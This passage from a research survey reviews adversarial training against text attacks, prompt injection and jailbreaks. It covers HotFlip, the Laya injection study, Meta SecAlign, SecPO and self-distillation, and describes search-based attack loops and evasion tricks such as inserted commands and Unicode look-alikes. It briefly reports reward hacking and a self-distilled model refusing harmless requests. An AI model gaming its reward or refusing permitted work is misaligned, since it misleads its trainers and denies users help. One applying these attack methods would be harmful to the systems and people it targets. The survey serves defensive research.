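dmz doesn't treat the project as strong evidence against adversarial training either, since poor choices in the training process could explain the weak results. Redwood's next step was to study simpler tasks in which a program can check for failures, so that it could run many more rounds.

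### Which examples helped

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of each source of training data. Redwood added the sources one at a time, always in the same order, and didn't train a classifier on the paraphrases or the tool-assisted rewrites alone. The paraphrases were based on the handwritten examples, and there were more than eight times as many of them. Redwood also didn't train a classifier on typos or on paraphrases of ordinary passages, which would have shown the effect of surface-level variation by itself. It didn't measure how much the tool's highlighting and its suggested replacements each contributed.

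Replacing some ordinary passages with this mixture of adversarial examples about doubled the time it took to break the classifier. Part of the benefit extended to an attack that was not yet in the training data, since contractors with the tool took longer to break the classifiers trained only on handwritten examples and paraphrases than to break the original. This was a modest test of durability, because contractors disguised injuries in short pieces of fiction in both the handwritten and the tool-assisted attacks. Ziegler thought the project had probably made little progress against some other attacks.

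## Text models tested on unfamiliar kinds of attack

Redwood trained and tested its injury classifier on much the same kind of attack. In two 2026 studies of text models, researchers trained copies of a model on attacks such as misspellings, inserted sentences or gradient-guided word swaps, then tested each copy on kinds of attack it had not trained on. The word swaps come from HotFlip, which adapts gradient methods from images to text.

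### How HotFlip chooses an edit

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but can't change a letter slightly. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, got round this by describing each letter as a row of zeros with a single 1, whose position shows which letter it is. Swapping letter *a* for letter *b* moves the 1. The gradient of the loss *L* then gives an estimate of the swap's effect:

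$$\text{estimated rise in loss} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_b} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_a}$$

Here *x<sub>a</sub>* and *x<sub>b</sub>* are the entries for the two letters. If the gradient is 0.2 for "d" and 1.1 for "P", replacing "d" with "P" should raise the loss by about 0.9. One gradient computation is enough to estimate the effect of every possible swap in the text, while an attacker without gradients would have to run the model on each one. In one news story, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed a classifier's prediction from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence.

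Ebrahimi and colleagues then trained a news classifier in four ways and attacked each version with HotFlip. The attack succeeded on 98.2% of texts after ordinary training and on 95.6% after training on random letter changes. Training with adversarial noise on the letters' embeddings (the numbers that represent each letter inside the network) lowered the rate to 87.4%, and training on HotFlip examples lowered it to 69.3%. The HotFlip-trained version also made the fewest mistakes on unaltered news.

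The test attack was stronger than the training attack, which made all its swaps at once without checking how they worked together. Training on attacks found by search therefore helped against a stronger search, while training on random variations hardly helped, much as Goodfellow and colleagues had found with FGSM and noise. But the test used only letter swaps, the same kind of edit used in HotFlip training.

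### Attacks on models that score text

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested transfer between kinds of attack on three types of model. A retriever searches a large collection for passages that answer a query, and a reranker puts the best of those passages in order. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, usually so that developers can train the chatbot to score higher. All three models score texts, and an attacker wants a bad text to get a high score.

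The researchers used five attacks:

- String edits insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words.
- HotFlip swaps replace tokens using gradients.
- Language-model swaps replace words with others that a second language model finds plausible in that place.
- Sentence insertion adds an unrelated sentence to a good text, and succeeds if the score rises at all.
- Query insertion adds the search query to an irrelevant passage, and succeeds if the passage then ranks first.

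The first three attacks search for up to 512 steps. At each step, they try 256 edited versions of an irrelevant passage or a rejected answer and keep the best 16. An attack succeeds if the irrelevant passage ranks first or the rejected answer outscores the preferred one.

This definition mostly avoids the old argument about whether a synonym swap has changed a text's correct label. But for the query "is caffeine an narcotic", swaps from a language model changed a passage about trees until it ended with rats craving coffee, and it then ranked first. The edited passage is no longer completely irrelevant, so the success rates for these swaps may overstate how often the models were wrong.

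An attacker can insert content into a passage without searching for wording that fools the model. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, put a random sentence at the start of relevant passages, and GPT-4o still gave 53% of them its highest relevance score. An attacker could use this to place an advert or misinformation near the top of search results.

### Five kinds of training and a combination

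For string edits, HotFlip swaps and inserted sentences, Tamber and colleagues altered each training text once and added a penalty to the ordinary loss if the score rose:

$$w \cdot \max\big(0,\; s(x') - s(x)\big)^2$$

Here, *s* is the model's score, *x* the original text, *x'* the altered one and *w* the weight of the penalty. If an edit raises the score from 2.0 to 2.3, the penalty is 0.09*w*. An edit that lowers the score has no penalty. For inserted queries, the penalty applies when the irrelevant passage outscores the relevant one.

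The PGD training changes the token embeddings instead of the text. It takes only one gradient step from a random starting point, whereas PGD usually takes several. Paraphrase training has another language model reword each text and penalises any difference between the classifier's scores for the two versions. Combined training uses string edits, HotFlip, PGD and inserted content, but leaves out paraphrases because they helped little.

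String-edit training is close to surface-level augmentation, since the paper describes no search for the most damaging edit. The study therefore compares edits that take little compute with gradient-guided ones. But no method searched for more than one step during training, so training strength in the paper means the penalty weight *w* or, for PGD, the size limit ε.

### What transferred

These are the results for the reranker at medium strength. The three middle columns give the average number of edits an attack needed, counting a failed attack as 512, and the last two give the share of insertions that succeeded:

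| Training | String edits | HotFlip swaps | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentence | Inserted query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1% | 3.08% |
| String edits | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0% | 3.05% |
| HotFlip | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8% | 2.96% |
| PGD | 168 | 76 | 91 | 20.1% | 3.29% |
| Inserted content | 112 | 52 | 83 | 0.20% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 114 | 55 | 88 | 21.1% | 2.57% |
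| Combined | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.32% | 0.03% |

Training on string edits or HotFlip made all three searches harder but barely helped against inserted sentences. Training on inserted content nearly eliminated successful insertions but made the reranker slightly weaker against edits.

Tamber and colleagues also trained each model at three strengths and measured how consistently robustness rose with strength. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two always rise together and 0 when they are unrelated. In this table, positive numbers always mean that stronger training gave more robustness:

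| Training | Language-model swaps: retriever | Reranker | Reward model | Inserted sentences: retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String edits | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.28 | −0.32 | 0.17 |
| HotFlip | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.28 |
| PGD | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.07 |
| Inserted content | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Paraphrases | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

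None of the models had trained on language-model swaps. Against these swaps, string-edit training produced a higher correlation than HotFlip training on the retriever and reranker, and nearly the same correlation on the reward model. Training on HotFlip, a gradient-guided attack, therefore gave no clear advantage over training on string edits, which need little compute, when the test used an unfamiliar attack. A deeper HotFlip search during training might have done better.

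Neither kind of gradient-based training reliably protected against inserted content. PGD's correlation of 0.58 on the retriever measures how consistent the improvement was, but the improvement was small. The strongest PGD training lowered the success of inserted sentences only from 31.2% to 27.0% on the retriever, and raised it from 2.3% to 4.0% on the reward model.

The reranker is the clearest example of training that made some attacks harder without protecting against another kind. With the heaviest penalty on string edits, an attacker needed an average of 450 string edits, compared with 160 for the lightest penalty. HotFlip attacks also became harder, requiring 168 swaps instead of 76. But inserted sentences still raised the score 23.4% of the time, slightly more often than with no adversarial training.

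Robustness transferred between edits and insertions more in some models than in others, so a developer can't assume that transfer found in one type of model will appear in another. On the reward model, training on inserted content raised the number of string edits needed from 98 to 163, a larger gain than PGD gave.

Combined training usually gave the best overall protection. On the reward model, it cut the success rate of string edits from 93.3% to 62.7% and of HotFlip swaps from 95.3% to 64.7%, slightly better than the specialised training in each case. Inserted sentences almost never worked. Average performance on ordinary tasks rose slightly for the retriever and reranker and fell by 0.4 points for the reward model. But the combined training included four of the five attacks. The fifth, language-model swaps, still succeeded 97% of the time, though the attacker needed 83 edits instead of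 49.

Success rates are this high partly because the attacker could try so many versions. Tamber and colleagues ran two searches for attacks on a retriever with the strongest string-edit training. The smaller search succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 72% against a retriever without the training. The larger search, which could try 16 times as many versions, succeeded 78% of the time against the retriever with the training and almost 100% against the one without it. The smaller search alone would have suggested that training cut successful attacks by nearly nine tenths.

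### A chatbot in training as the attacker

Reward models also face reward hacking, an unintended process that resembles an adaptive attack. When developers train a chatbot to get high scores, the training favours any answer that the reward model overrates, so the chatbot keeps adjusting to the reward model's mistakes.

Tamber and colleagues trained a chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with an ordinary reward model and with robust ones, which had received the combined adversarial training. With the robust ones, the chatbot's word probabilities drifted less from their starting values. A separate language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the chatbots' answers to 1,774 prompts. It judged the answers from the chatbot trained with the medium-strength robust reward model better 46.3% of the time and those from the chatbot trained with the ordinary one better 42.6% of the time. The rest were ties.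 When training penalised drift more heavily, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%.

The improvement is small but statistically significant, and it came against an attacker whose methods the researchers had not chosen in advance. Greater accuracy could also explain it, since the medium-strength version of the reward model was about a point more accurate on ordinary tests. But the high-strength version was only 0.2 points more accurate and gave similar results, which suggests that robustness contributed. The researchers didn't count individual cases of reward hacking. They also didn't test reward models trained on a single kind of attack, so it is unclear which part of the combination helped.

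### Laya and the held-out families

In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and Akhil P (2026) separated training attacks from test attacks more strictly. They attacked Laya, a model that reads a text and a question and gives a probability to each of several named options. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) describes Laya as an open-weight model with the same interface as Jev, a hosted decision model. If software uses such a model to sort support tickets without anyone reading them, a customer who writes "answer neutral" at the end of a complaint may be able to choose how the software handles it.

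Khan and Akhil P wrote 81 automatic edits and applied each of them to 566 short texts. They divided most of the edits into families and decided in advance which ones a defence could use:

| Family | Use | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Build | Adds an order to choose a particular option |
| Leaked labels | Build | Adds a bare label, such as "Label: neutral" |
| Character noise | Build | Adds typos, capitals, Cyrillic look-alikes or invisible spaces |
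| Boilerplate | Build | Adds routine text, such as a notice about a postal address |
| New sentences | Held out | Adds reworded commands, fake model replies or claims that a reviewer has confirmed the answer |
| Descriptions and decoys | Held out | Changes an option's description or adds a false option |
| Unicode tricks | Held out | Adds soft hyphens, combining accents, Greek look-alikes and similar characters |
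| Disguised commands and floods | Held out | Spells commands with digits, or repeats sentences that name the wanted option |
| New boilerplate | Held out | Adds different routine text |

An attack aimed at a particular option succeeds if Laya chooses that option, while character edits and boilerplate succeed if they lead to any wrong answer. The results include only texts that a model had labelled correctly before the attack.

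They fine-tuned Laya on 2,818 ordinary rows plus 761 extra ones. For the control, the extra rows were exact copies of existing rows. For the other models, they were the same copies with attacks from the build families added. All the models therefore had the same amount of training. The table gives the control's attack success rate and the change, in percentage points, for each training family:

| Held-out attack | Control | Commands | Leaked labels | Character noise | Boilerplate | All four |
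|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sentences | 34.3% | −30.0 | −29.1 | −4.5 | −15.8 | −30.0 |
| Descriptions and decoys | 5.2% | −3.6 | −2.1 | +0.1 | −1.8 | −2.1 |
| Unicode tricks | 34.7% | −2.2 | −1.0 | −3.7 | −1.8 | −3.0 |
| Disguised commands and floods | 16.5% | −9.6 | −11.1 | −2.0 | −6.5 | −8.6 |
| New boilerplate | 17.0% | +0.4 | +0.3 | +6.2 | −7.7 | −7.4 |

Training on all four build families cut the success rate of new sentences from 33% to 3%. The paper's figure for character edits fell less, from 25% to 20%, but it averages the Unicode tricks with the new boilerplate. The success rate of Unicode tricks alone fell by only 3 points, from about 35%. The control's rate varies slightly between comparisons because each uses only the texts that both models had classified correctly.

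### Why sentences transferred and characters didn't

Khan and Akhil P had predicted in writing that training on one family of attacks would help little against others. They were wrong about sentences, since training on commands alone worked as well against new sentences as training on all four families.

Another of their experiments suggests why. They added single sentences to the texts and measured how often the released version of Laya, before any of this fine-tuning, switched to the attacker's option. It switched only 5% of the time after a command that named no option, but 40% of the time after a harmless remark that a team with the option's name was on holiday. Even a sentence denying that the option was correct made it switch 32% of the time.

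Most of the attack's effect therefore came from the option's name. The new sentences all contained an option name too, so they exploited the same weakness as the training sentences despite their unfamiliar wording. A model that had learned to ignore an option name in an added sentence would resist them all.

Training on boilerplate, a surface-level variation that contained no commands and targeted no option, still cut the success of new attack sentences by about 16 points. That was half the benefit of training on commands. The model may have learned to give less weight to anything added to a text, though the researchers didn't test that explanation.

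Character edits exploit a different weakness, which is how Laya divides text into tokens. An invisible character inside a word breaks it into unfamiliar pieces. Khan and Akhil P measured the damage on v1, an earlier fine-tune on the same 2,818 rows without the extra ones. With an invisible space after every character, v1 lost 72% of its correct answers. Across 16 character edits, the damage increased with the growth in the number of tokens (rank correlation 0.96).

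Training on character noise reduced the success of character-noise attacks by only 5.8 points, so there was little protection to transfer to the Unicode tricks. The result reflects a failure of training as much as a failure of transfer. The study also cannot show whether training on more character-noise examples, or searching for the worst edits, would have worked better.

Cleaning the text before Laya read it did far more. One program removed invisible characters and accents and replaced look-alikes with ordinary letters, which cut the success of Unicode tricks against v1 from 34.9% to 1.5%. Khan and Akhil P wrote this program with the held-out families in mind, so it doesn't show how cleaning would handle a new trick. They built another program from the build families alone and finalized its code before seeing any held-out results. It cut the success of commands and leaked labels by 72%,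 but the success of new sentences by only 27%.

Training on character-level edits has worked better elsewhere. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, fine-tuned BERT to detect spam text messages, using extra examples with either an added letter or invisible characters, then tested it on seven other attacks. On similar edits, such as deleted or swapped letters, it scored within 2.3 points of a version trained on every attack. But BERT had already caught at least 94% of those messages without any adversarial training, so there was little room for improvement.

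Look-alike letters from other alphabets were a harder test, cutting BERT's detection of spam from 99.0% to 41.3%. Training on added letters and invisible characters raised detection to 79.7%, recovering about two thirds of the loss, while training that included look-alikes raised it to 99.5%. Salman and colleagues conclude that the protection is "class-bounded", meaning it holds within a type of edit but weakens outside it. Their attacks were milder than many of those on Laya, since the visible edits changed at most one character in each spam keyword. The study also reused attacked messages made earlier, so new attacks on the retrained model might do more damage.

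A model can also resist text edits but follow inserted commands when it has not been trained against either attack for a study. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionRobust*, tested 30 decision models on a collection of attacks. One small model, GLiNER2.5-Decide-340M, had the lowest error rate against text edits, at 11.4%, but inserted commands made it choose the attacker's answer 55.3% of the time. Because the researchers had selected attacks that fooled several models, the difference between the two rates is more informative than the size of either.

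The Laya results have a narrower basis. A language model wrote all 566 texts, and language models labeled them. Every model in the study is built on ModernBERT-large, and each adversarial fine-tune was run only once. A second run of v1 differed from the first by about one point on average. That variation is too small to explain the large effect on new sentences, but it may explain some of the changes of 1 or 2 points.

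Khan and Akhil P also wrote both the build and the held-out families by hand, and most families contain only a few edits. Another attacker's sentences might work quite differently. The 2,818 rows shared by every fine-tune already included 109 examples of sentences that tried to steer the answer, so none of the fine-tuned models, including the control, was completely new to such attacks.

### Choosing the best of many strings

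The success rates so far are averages over fixed strings, but a real attacker can try several and keep whichever works. Khan and Akhil P estimated the effect by choosing the best of 34 held-out strings for each text. They also repeated the test with smaller random selections:

| Strings tried | Released Laya | Fine-tune v1 | Trained on commands | Trained on all four build families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
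| One | 39.6% | 23.2% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| Best of 5 | 76.1% | 53.9% | 15.4% | 15.0% |
| Best of 10 | 84.2% | 65.3% | 26.4% | 26.2% |
| Best of 34 | 93.9% | 87.0% | 57.1% | 57.9% |

An average string succeeds about 5% of the time against the model trained on all four build families, but an attacker who can choose from all 34 strings succeeds 58% of the time. If the strings had worked independently, the attacker would have succeeded about 84% of the time, so the failures were partly concentrated on the same texts.

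Training still helped, but its advantage shrank. Compared with v1, it cut the attacker's success by 77% for an average string and by 33% for the best of 34. Training on commands alone gave almost the same results at every number of tries, so the variety of the four build families made almost no difference here.

Some of the attacker's gain comes from avoiding weak strings. Against v1, the strongest single string, which imitated the model's own output, worked 61% of the time, so choosing a different string for each text added another 26 points. Some of the 34 strings change an option's description or add an option. An attacker who controls only the text couldn't use those, and would do somewhat worse than the table suggests.

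Lan and colleagues measured the same kind of gain with fewer choices. They tried four wordings of an inserted command in two places, on six models. Against Jev, the best single combination caused an error on 31.6% of the texts, while at least one combination caused an error on 54.4%. Across the six models, this gain ranged from 8.5 to 25.6 points.

Choosing from a fixed list is still a weak form of search. None of the attacks on Laya used its gradients or the results of earlier attempts to write better strings, and Khan and Akhil P expect that an attacker who did so could succeed more often. The study gives good evidence that the kind of attack used in training matters. But its training examples were handwritten, with no search involved, so it doesn't show whether training on the strongest sentences a search could find would have held up better.

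## Language-model defences under adaptive attack

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to help with something its developer has trained it to refuse, such as building a weapon. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads while doing a task for someone else. The commands that Khan and Akhil P added to Laya's texts were a simple kind of prompt injection. Developers usually defend a model by training it on examples of such attacks, paired with the answers it should have given. Some also train a separate classifier to detect and block attacks.

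Many developers then test the defence on a fixed collection of attacks that worked against older models. The scores are often excellent, but these tests have the same weakness as the fixed tests of image defences.

### Training on known attacks

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. They chose an attack to suit each defence and gave it plenty of computing time. In most of their automated attacks, a language model proposes a text, a program tries it on the defended system and scores the result, and the attacking model uses the score to improve the text.

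Three of the twelve defences train the model itself on attacks. Circuit Breakers defends against jailbreaks, while StruQ and Meta SecAlign defend against prompt injection. All three use a mixture of fixed rules and optimisation to make their training examples. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) explain in *SecPO* that Meta SecAlign's examples are especially simple. Its developers took an ordinary task, used a set template to insert an instruction from another task, and trained the model to prefer the answer to the original task.

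Meta SecAlign's developers reported a 2% attack success rate on the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents do office tasks with tools such as email and calendars. When Nasr and colleagues tested the model on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, the fixed attacks succeeded 5% of the time and the researchers' search succeeded 96%. The search always succeeded against the ordinary Llama model on which Meta SecAlign is based. The median number of attempts before a success was 14 against Llama and 37 against Meta SecAlign, so the training slowed the attacks but rarely prevented them from succeeding.

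The other two defences did no better. Adaptive attacks succeeded against Circuit Breakers on 100% of the requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and against StruQ in every case tested. A later test of Circuit Breakers shows that a single attack can miss such weaknesses. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) tried 100 harmful requests on a Llama model with this defence. GCG, a gradient-guided search for text to add to a prompt, never succeeded, but for 98 of the requests, at least one of five attack methods did.

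Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with those of image classifiers, where only training that searches for new attacks throughout has given substantial robustness.

### Classifiers that screen for attacks

Four of the twelve defences are classifiers that screen text for attacks. Three of them are BERT-type models that their developers fine-tuned on harmless prompts and known attacks, and the fourth, Model Armor, is a proprietary Google product. These are the results when each one guarded an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro:

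| Classifier | Success of fixed attacks | Success of search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

PIGuard had a perfect score on the fixed attacks but a 71% failure rate under search. It was still the most robust of the four, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. Many of the successful injections resembled routine office notes, so a classifier strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of harmless text.

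The search used the classifier's confidence score as feedback, which a real attacker may not have. But people also got past these classifiers in a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Both people and the automated search attempted 29 of the scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 tries, while at least one person succeeded in every one. This comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

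People can also use kinds of attack that automated tests leave out. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had people attack defended models over several messages. These attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time, while the reported success rates of automated single-message attacks on the same defences were below 10%. Both the attacker and the number of messages changed, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

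### Searching for injections during training

These failures leave open whether training on stronger attacks would work better. Adversarial training is especially compute-intensive for language models because it needs new attacks at every step, and strong text attacks are slow to find.

Chen, Peng and colleagues considered three ways to find injections. Training an attacking model alongside the defended one would take too much computing power for most researchers. The fastest gradient-guided attacks need about a minute on one graphics processor (GPU) per example, or roughly 320 GPU-hours for their 19,157 training examples. They chose the third option, a version of an attack called PAIR, in which language models write and judge the attacks:

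1. An attacking model proposes eight injections for each training example.
2. The current version of the defended model responds to all of them.
3. A judge model scores how far each response follows the injected instruction and suggests improvements.
4. The attacking model uses this feedback to propose eight more.

After 30 rounds, the defended model trains on the best of the 240 injections. The attacker and judge are commercial models that can handle many requests at once, so the program can run the search on a batch of examples in parallel.

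Training Llama-3.1-8B in this way took 18 hours on 16 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours. That is only slightly less than the gradient-guided search alone would have needed, and it excludes the commercial models' computing on about 4.6 million injections. Reusing the results saved more computing. The researchers kept the best injections and trained a bigger model, Qwen3.6-27B, on them in seven hours on eight GPUs, without any new attacks.

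### A different training loss

SecPO also changes the loss that Meta SecAlign uses. Both methods train on pairs of answers, a safe answer *y<sub>w</sub>* that does the user's task and an unsafe answer *y<sub>l</sub>* that follows the injection. Let *g*(*x*) be a model's preference for the safe answer on input *x*:

$$g(x) = \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$$

Here π is the probability that the model gives to an answer. The loss compares the new model's preference with a reference value taken from the old, undefended model:

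$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_{\text{new}}(x_{\text{inj}}) - g_{\text{ref}}\,]\big)$$

*x*<sub>inj</sub> is the input with the injection, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>), and β is 0.1. Meta SecAlign measures the reference on the injected input, where the old model behaves badly, while SecPO measures it on the same input without the injection, where the old model behaves well.

Suppose the old model's preference for the safe answer is 60 without the injection and −40 with it, and training has so far brought the new model's preference to 0, so both answers are equally likely. The strength of the push from each example is proportional to σ(−β[*g*<sub>new</sub> − *g*<sub>ref</sub>]). This is σ(−4), or about 0.02, with Meta SecAlign's loss, and σ(6), or nearly 1, with SecPO's. Meta SecAlign's loss has almost stopped correcting the model, even though both answers are still equally likely,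 because 0 is already much better than −40.

### Results against unseen searches

Chen, Peng and colleagues tested each finished model with three attacks that they had not used in training. Genetic is the search that Nasr and colleagues had used on AgentDojo, and TAP is another search guided by a language model. Both could make up to 800 attempts per task. PISmith trains a new attacking model against each defended model and then makes ten attempts per task. The table gives the attack success rates:

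| Model | Attack | No defence | Meta SecAlign | Searched injections, old loss | Searched injections, SecPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Genetic | 100% | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama | TAP | 100% | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama | PISmith | 98.7% | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen | Genetic | 100% | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen | TAP | 100% | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen | PISmith | 98.1% | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

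On a fixed set of injections, the two defended Llama models had been almost equal, with attack success rates of 1.8% for Meta SecAlign and 1.4% for SecPO. Under the Genetic search, the rates were 89.1% for Meta SecAlign and 12.3% for SecPO. A developer with only the fixed test would have had little reason to choose the more resource-intensive training.

The searched injections account for much of the improvement, since they cut the Genetic rate on Llama from 89.1% to 29.2% with the loss unchanged. On Qwen, they cut it only to 60.9%. The benefit may be smaller because Qwen trained on a fixed batch of attacks made against Llama, though other differences between the models could also matter. The fixed batch still helped far more than the apparently fixed batch of PGD images did in the experiment by Ghamizi and colleagues. This may be because the search ran throughout Llama's training, so the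 batch includes attacks that fooled partly hardened versions of Llama.

The researchers also tried the saved injections with SecOPD, a different way of training Qwen, substituting them for SecOPD's original injections and leaving the rest of the data unchanged. The Genetic attack's success rate fell from 86.7% to 34.4%, and PISmith's fell from 9.0% to 0.4%. This is good evidence that better training attacks help, but strength alone may not explain the improvement. The saved injections were probably also more varied, because the program prompted the attacking model for diverse ones.

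Robustness also transferred to new settings. The training examples contained no agents using tools, yet on 80 AgentDojo scenarios the Genetic search succeeded 8.8% of the time against the SecPO version of Qwen, compared with 78.8% against the Meta SecAlign version. An attacker that wrote instructions on images never succeeded against the SecPO version, even with 1,600 attempts per task, but succeeded 77% to 100% of the time against the Meta SecAlign version. Average performance on six ordinary benchmarks stayed about the same.

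The average cost of a successful AgentDojo attack rose from $5.92 to $34.90. This cost is a measure of durability similar to Redwood's minutes per attack. The injections that still worked often presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. The main tests were all automated and relied on inserted instructions, so they don't measure how well the model would resist skilled human attackers, who have found weaknesses that automated searches missed.

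### More varied jailbreaks

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) introduced distributional adversarial training (DAT) to make training attacks more varied. A text generator writes many new versions of harmful requests, and a local search then looks for a damaging change to each. Because DAT combines variety with search, we can't tell from its overall score which matters more.

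Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested the released DAT models against their own method, adversarial self-distillation. An attack counts as successful here if any of the five methods worked on a request. The last two columns show how often each model helped with 250 harmless requests that sound harmful:

| Training | Any attack succeeds, Qwen | Any attack succeeds, Llama | Harmless requests answered, Qwen | Harmless requests answered, Llama |
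|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 100% | 84% | 80% |
| DAT | 44% | 47% | 50% | 42% |
| Self-distillation | 14% | 8% | 31% | 44% |

DAT was weakest against PAIR, which succeeded on 35% of requests with Qwen and 38% with Llama. GCG succeeded on no more than 6%, so testing with GCG alone would have made DAT look much more robust.

DAT's Qwen model had also learned a narrow way to begin a refusal, and had not learned to recover once it had started to comply. Of 100,000 sampled responses to plain harmful requests, 99.66% were identical. When the researchers forced the model to start with the first eight tokens of a harmful answer, it no longer refused directly. Sometimes it continued the harmful answer, but more often its text broke down.

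Self-distillation tries to teach that recovery. In each round, the researchers make new attacks against the current model, which then writes its own answers to the attacked requests. A frozen copy of the same model sees the original request, which it usually refuses. At every point in a harmful answer, training moves the attacked model's next-token probabilities *p* closer to the copy's probabilities *q* by reducing

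$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where *v* runs over the possible tokens. Suppose there are only two options, and the attacked model gives a 90% probability to complying and 10% to refusing, while the copy gives 5% and 95%. The distance is 0.9 log(0.9/0.05) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.95), or about 2.4. It falls to zero when the two models agree. After the same forced openings, the self-distilled Qwen model refused more often than DAT's at every length tested.

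Self-distillation's lead over DAT can't be credited to stronger or more varied attacks alone, because the training target changed too. The comparison also favours self-distillation because both versions of it were trained on four of the five kinds of attack used in the test. The fifth was asking the plain harmful request many times, and only the Llama version was also trained on that. The harmful requests in the test were new to both versions.

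Some of the robustness came from refusing too much. Self-distilled Qwen answered only 31% of the harmless requests. For example, it called stopping a Python process inappropriate and then gave the commands anyway.

### Many directions inside the model

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the value of variety more directly in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*. They used a form of latent adversarial training, which changes the numbers inside a model instead of the words in its prompt and so avoids the slow search through text. Earlier versions of this training usually pushed the model in one direction at a time, often towards a fixed harmful answer.

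The new method learns up to 512 directions together. It adds each one at an early layer and measures the average shift it causes at a later layer. These shifts form the columns of a matrix *C*, and the attack tries to maximise

$$\lVert C \rVert_* = \sum_i s_i$$

where the *s<sub>i</sub>* are the singular values of *C*, which measure how far the shifts spread out in independent directions. Two identical shifts of length 1 have singular values √2 and 0, which add up to about 1.4. Two perpendicular shifts of the same length have singular values 1 and 1, which add up to 2. The attack therefore scores higher for larger shifts and for shifts that differ from one another. The researchers then train the model to refuse harmful requests under all the directions and to keep its usual answers to harmless ones.

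Chen, Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B. Training on the 64 most dissimilar directions gave about the same robustness as training on all 512, and both did better than training on one direction aimed at a fixed answer. They conclude that variety is the main source of the benefit. The result shows that adding hundreds more directions wasn't necessary. But they didn't test 64 similar directions, and the single direction came from a different kind of attack, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from the effects of the number of directions and the attack method.

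Results on text jailbreaks also suggest that variety helps against unfamiliar attacks. On CodeChameleon, which disguises requests as code, undefended Qwen had a harmfulness score of 23.3 (lower is safer), compared with 19.4 for DAT and 6.3 for the new method. The gap between DAT and the new method was much smaller on TAP, at 12.7 and 11.6. The paper doesn't make clear whether the researchers reran the searches on each defended model. If they didn't, the models could be weaker than these scores suggest.

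### Training on plain harmful requests

A defence can also improve without training on any jailbreaks. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small add-on that strengthens or weakens some of the model's attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of the text. The add-on learns from refusals that the undefended model already gives, so it may mainly make existing refusal behaviour more reliable.

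The main experiment used only 30 training examples, of which 15 were harmless, five were plain harmful requests, five were jailbreaks written by people and five were GCG attacks. The defended versions of five language models rejected an average of 96.58% of harmful prompts from nine kinds of attack, six of which were not in the training set.

For the adaptive tests, Obidov and colleagues used versions trained on 15 plain harmful requests and 15 harmless ones, with no jailbreaks at all. They then ran GCG and PAIR directly against each defended model. The average rejection rates were:

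| Attack | No defence | Trained on plain requests |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 88.9% |
| PAIR | 48.9% | 81.5% |

This is evidence that training without hard attacks can still help against adaptive ones. The overall rejection rate of 85.23% is lower than the 96.58% in the main experiment, but the two experiments used different training data and tests. The adaptive tests didn't include versions trained on all three kinds of harmful prompt, so they can't show whether jailbreak examples would have added protection.

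The attacks may also have been too weak to reveal the difference. Undefended Llama-3.1 rejected 90.6% of the GCG attacks, which left little room for any defence to improve. The searches by Nasr and colleagues succeeded far more often, though against other models and on other tasks. Running those searches against both versions of AttentionSwitch would better test whether plain requests are enough.

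### A classifier for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers for use in a real product. Their probes are small classifiers that use Gemini 2.5 Flash's internal activations to predict whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. Gemini computes these activations anyway, so a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a separate language model.

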